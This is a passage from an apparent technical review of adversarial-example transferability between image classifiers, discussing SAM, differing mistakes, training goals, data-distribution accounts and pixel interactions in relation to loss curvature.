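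The SAM column shows the result of an intervention, which was to train the networks with SAM. The effect was even larger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the share of low scores at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. SAM didn't make the features harder to change. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation needed to change them was about 3/255 per pixel with or without SAM, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues concluded that SAM protects specifically against bugs. However, they compared each SAM network with other SAM networks, so the drop may also mean that SAM makes networks more alike.

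The results suggest that sharp local maxima specific to one network's loss surface explain the bugs, while features shared between networks explain most of the other examples.

### When two networks make different mistakes

Two networks can also react to the same perturbation in different ways. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, recorded whether the target gave the same wrong label as the source, a different wrong label or the correct one. They ran targeted attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L2 limit of 1. These are VGG-16's answers, as shares of the examples that fooled ResNet-18:

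| VGG-16's answer | Computed on ResNet-18 alone | Computed on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 85.3% | 64.9% |
| Different wrong label | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Same wrong label | 9.3% | 28.0% |

Waseda and colleagues report that adding DenseNet-121 to the attack reduced the number of different mistakes from 250 to 216. But the combined attack also fooled ResNet-18 much less often, so different mistakes rose as a share of the examples that fooled it. The clearer change is that the share of same mistakes tripled, which fits their view that attacking several networks favours patterns that all of them use.

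On STL-10, another set of small photographs, about 20% of one-step targeted examples caused two networks to make different mistakes, even when the networks had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations led the networks to make the same mistake more often, but not to make different mistakes less often, so stopping too close to the decision boundary can't be the only reason examples fail to transfer.

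To explain the different mistakes, Waseda and colleagues attacked two networks at once, steering each towards its own random wrong label. On CIFAR-10 this worked for more than 90% of images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, once with the first network's wrong labels and once with the second's. For the pair ResNet-18 and VGG-16, three of the four new networks scored between 51.3% and 71.0% on ordinary photographs. Waseda and colleagues also count the fourth as a success, but it scored 10.2%, which is no better than guessing. Apart from that case, a single image evidently carried useful patterns for two wrong labels, and each network predicted the label whose pattern it relied on more.

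This account adds something new, because a private maximum on the source doesn't predict which wrong label the target will give. But the account covers only a small part of the failures. Of the 4,160 examples in the first column that didn't reproduce ResNet-18's wrong label, VGG-16 classified 3,910 correctly and gave the other 250 a different wrong label. VGG-16 may have ignored any patterns in the correctly classified images, or there may have been none, and the relabelling experiment didn't test these two possibilities separately.

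### Models with different training goals

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* treats non-robust features as properties of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they also depend on what the network learned to do. It compares networks trained for four different goals: predicting labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise. Non-robust features useful for one goal were not useful for the others, and adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained for different goals.

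The same reasoning may apply to models that combine images and text, such as CLIP. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues described earlier, targeted examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 often worked on DenseNet-121 but almost never on CLIP. Different features could explain that contrast, but CLIP also differs from DenseNet-121 in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training goal.

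The geometric explanation has to change for a language model that reads only text, because text consists of discrete tokens and there is no continuous surface of slightly altered inputs. One could call a text a local maximum if no single-token change raises the loss, but the curvature measurements from image networks don't measure how common such texts are. The explanation based on features needs less adjustment, since two language models can also rely on different patterns in their training text.

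### Moving away from natural images

Networks classify images reliably when the images resemble the training data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) inferred in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* that a perturbation should transfer if it moves an image away from natural images of its true label. An ordinary attack may cross the source network's decision boundary without moving the image away from those natural images, in which case other networks still recognise it.

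The ideal attack direction would come from the gradient of log p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the density of natural images with label y. Nobody knows this density, so Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the source to make its own gradient resemble the density's. Integration by parts removes the unknown term and leaves a quantity that they can minimise over the training images:

average of ‖∇L‖² − 2 tr(H)

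Here L is the source's loss, H is its Hessian over inputs, and tr is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

Transfer improved greatly. With a ResNet-50 source and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the success rate of an ordinary ten-step attack rose from 20.9% to 95.6% on Inception-v3 and from 3.8% to 58.5% on ViT. The targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 2.7% to 94.2%. Reversing the sign of the extra term sharply reduced transfer.

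It is less clear that the data distribution is the reason. The first term penalises the input gradient, like the penalties that made source models smoother in earlier experiments. The second term rewards upward curvature at the training images, so the method differs from ordinary smoothing, but it still reshapes the loss surface. The integration by parts also assumes that the gradient varies smoothly, which it doesn't in a ReLU network.

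There is a further mismatch in the goal itself. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(x)

A perfect classifier would supply only the first term on the right. To match the left side, the network must also represent how natural the image looks, which may partly explain why ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 61.1%.

Zhu and colleagues checked where their examples ended up. A detector rated them as less like natural images than ordinary adversarial examples are, but it relies on a classifier's scores, so it isn't independent of the networks. Their attack also made perturbations computed on different networks more alike, whereas those from the ordinary attack had correlations of around zero.

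*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* reports that transfer depends partly on the image. Some images fool several networks after a little random noise is added, and adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better, whichever network is the source. The paper suggests that such images lie where natural images are rare and networks have had little training.

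*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) describes a measure of how well an attack's direction aligns with the direction away from the data distribution. To compare the data-distribution explanation directly with the geometric one, researchers could compute this measure for pairs of examples from one source that are equally flat and have equal loss. If the better-aligned example usually transferred, the data distribution would explain something about transfer that flatness does not.

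### Pixel changes that work only together

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) examines how the parts of a perturbation combine. Let v be the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for the correct one. Suppose v is −1 on the clean image, −0.8 after changing either of two pixels alone, and 1 after changing both. If the two effects added up, v would be −0.6 after changing both. The interaction between the pixels is the difference between 1 and −0.6, which is 1.6.

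For n pixel values, the average interaction is

1/(n − 1) × average over i of { [v(all) − v(all but i)] − [v(i alone) − v(none)] }

where v(all) is the value with the whole perturbation in place. The first bracket is what pixel i's change is worth at the end of the attack, and the second is what it is worth at the start. On a sharp, isolated peak, undoing one change costs a lot, while making one change alone achieves little, so the interaction is large.

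The link with curvature is almost exact for small perturbations. Expanding v to second order around the clean image turns the average interaction into

1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ rᵢ Hᵢⱼ rⱼ, over all pairs with i ≠ j

where r is the perturbation and H is the Hessian of v. This is the curvature along the perturbation, without the part that comes from each pixel separately. The interaction account therefore mostly describes the geometric one in other terms.

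Wang and colleagues tested eight source–target pairs of ResNets and DenseNets on ImageNet and found that perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well. They kept the L2 length of the perturbations fixed, but each data point was an average over all test images for one attack setting. So the result, like the earlier correlations between flatness and transfer, doesn't show which individual examples failed.

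They also proved that an iterated attack has, on average, at least as much interaction as a single step of roughly comparable size, and that averaging over noise tends to reduce interaction. A direct penalty on interactions improved transfer. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) later derived the negative link between interaction and transfer, but the derivation depends on two assumptions about what makes perturbations transfer.

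Low interaction isn't enough for transfer. In the linear two-pixel example, the interaction is zero and the adversarial example still fails to transfer. A peak can also be sharp with zero interaction, as it would be if v were a sum of narrow spikes, one for each pixel. If a network has adversarial examples like that, testing whether they transfer would show which of the two properties matters.

### Telling a private feature from a private maximum

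Adding a pattern that only the source network uses raises only the source's loss. If that loss rises and then falls as the pattern gets stronger, the source has a local maximum that the target lacks. The features account then explains why the maximum exists, and the local-maximum account describes how the attack ended there, so the two are compatible.

Different features and local maxima don't always occur together. In the task that Tramèr and colleagues built from altered 3s and 7s, transfer failed because the models used different features, although the linear model's loss had no local maximum. Nakkiran's examples may show the reverse. They contain almost nothing that a new network can learn, so if they do sit at local maxima specific to one network, those maxima don't come from useful features.

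Researchers could separate these cases by running the relabelling experiment on ordinary adversarial examples that fail to transfer. They would take examples with random wrong labels from one source, split them by whether they fooled a given target, and match the two groups for size, loss and perturbation length. They would then train a new network on the failed group and test it on ordinary photographs. If it scored well above chance, the failed examples would contain real patterns that the target doesn't use. A score near chance would suggest quirks of the source instead, and measuring sharpness at the same examples would show whether those quirks are peaks. Existing results don't settle which explanation applies to ordinary failures, because Ilyas and colleagues trained on all their examples together, while Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues used examples built specifically not to transfer.
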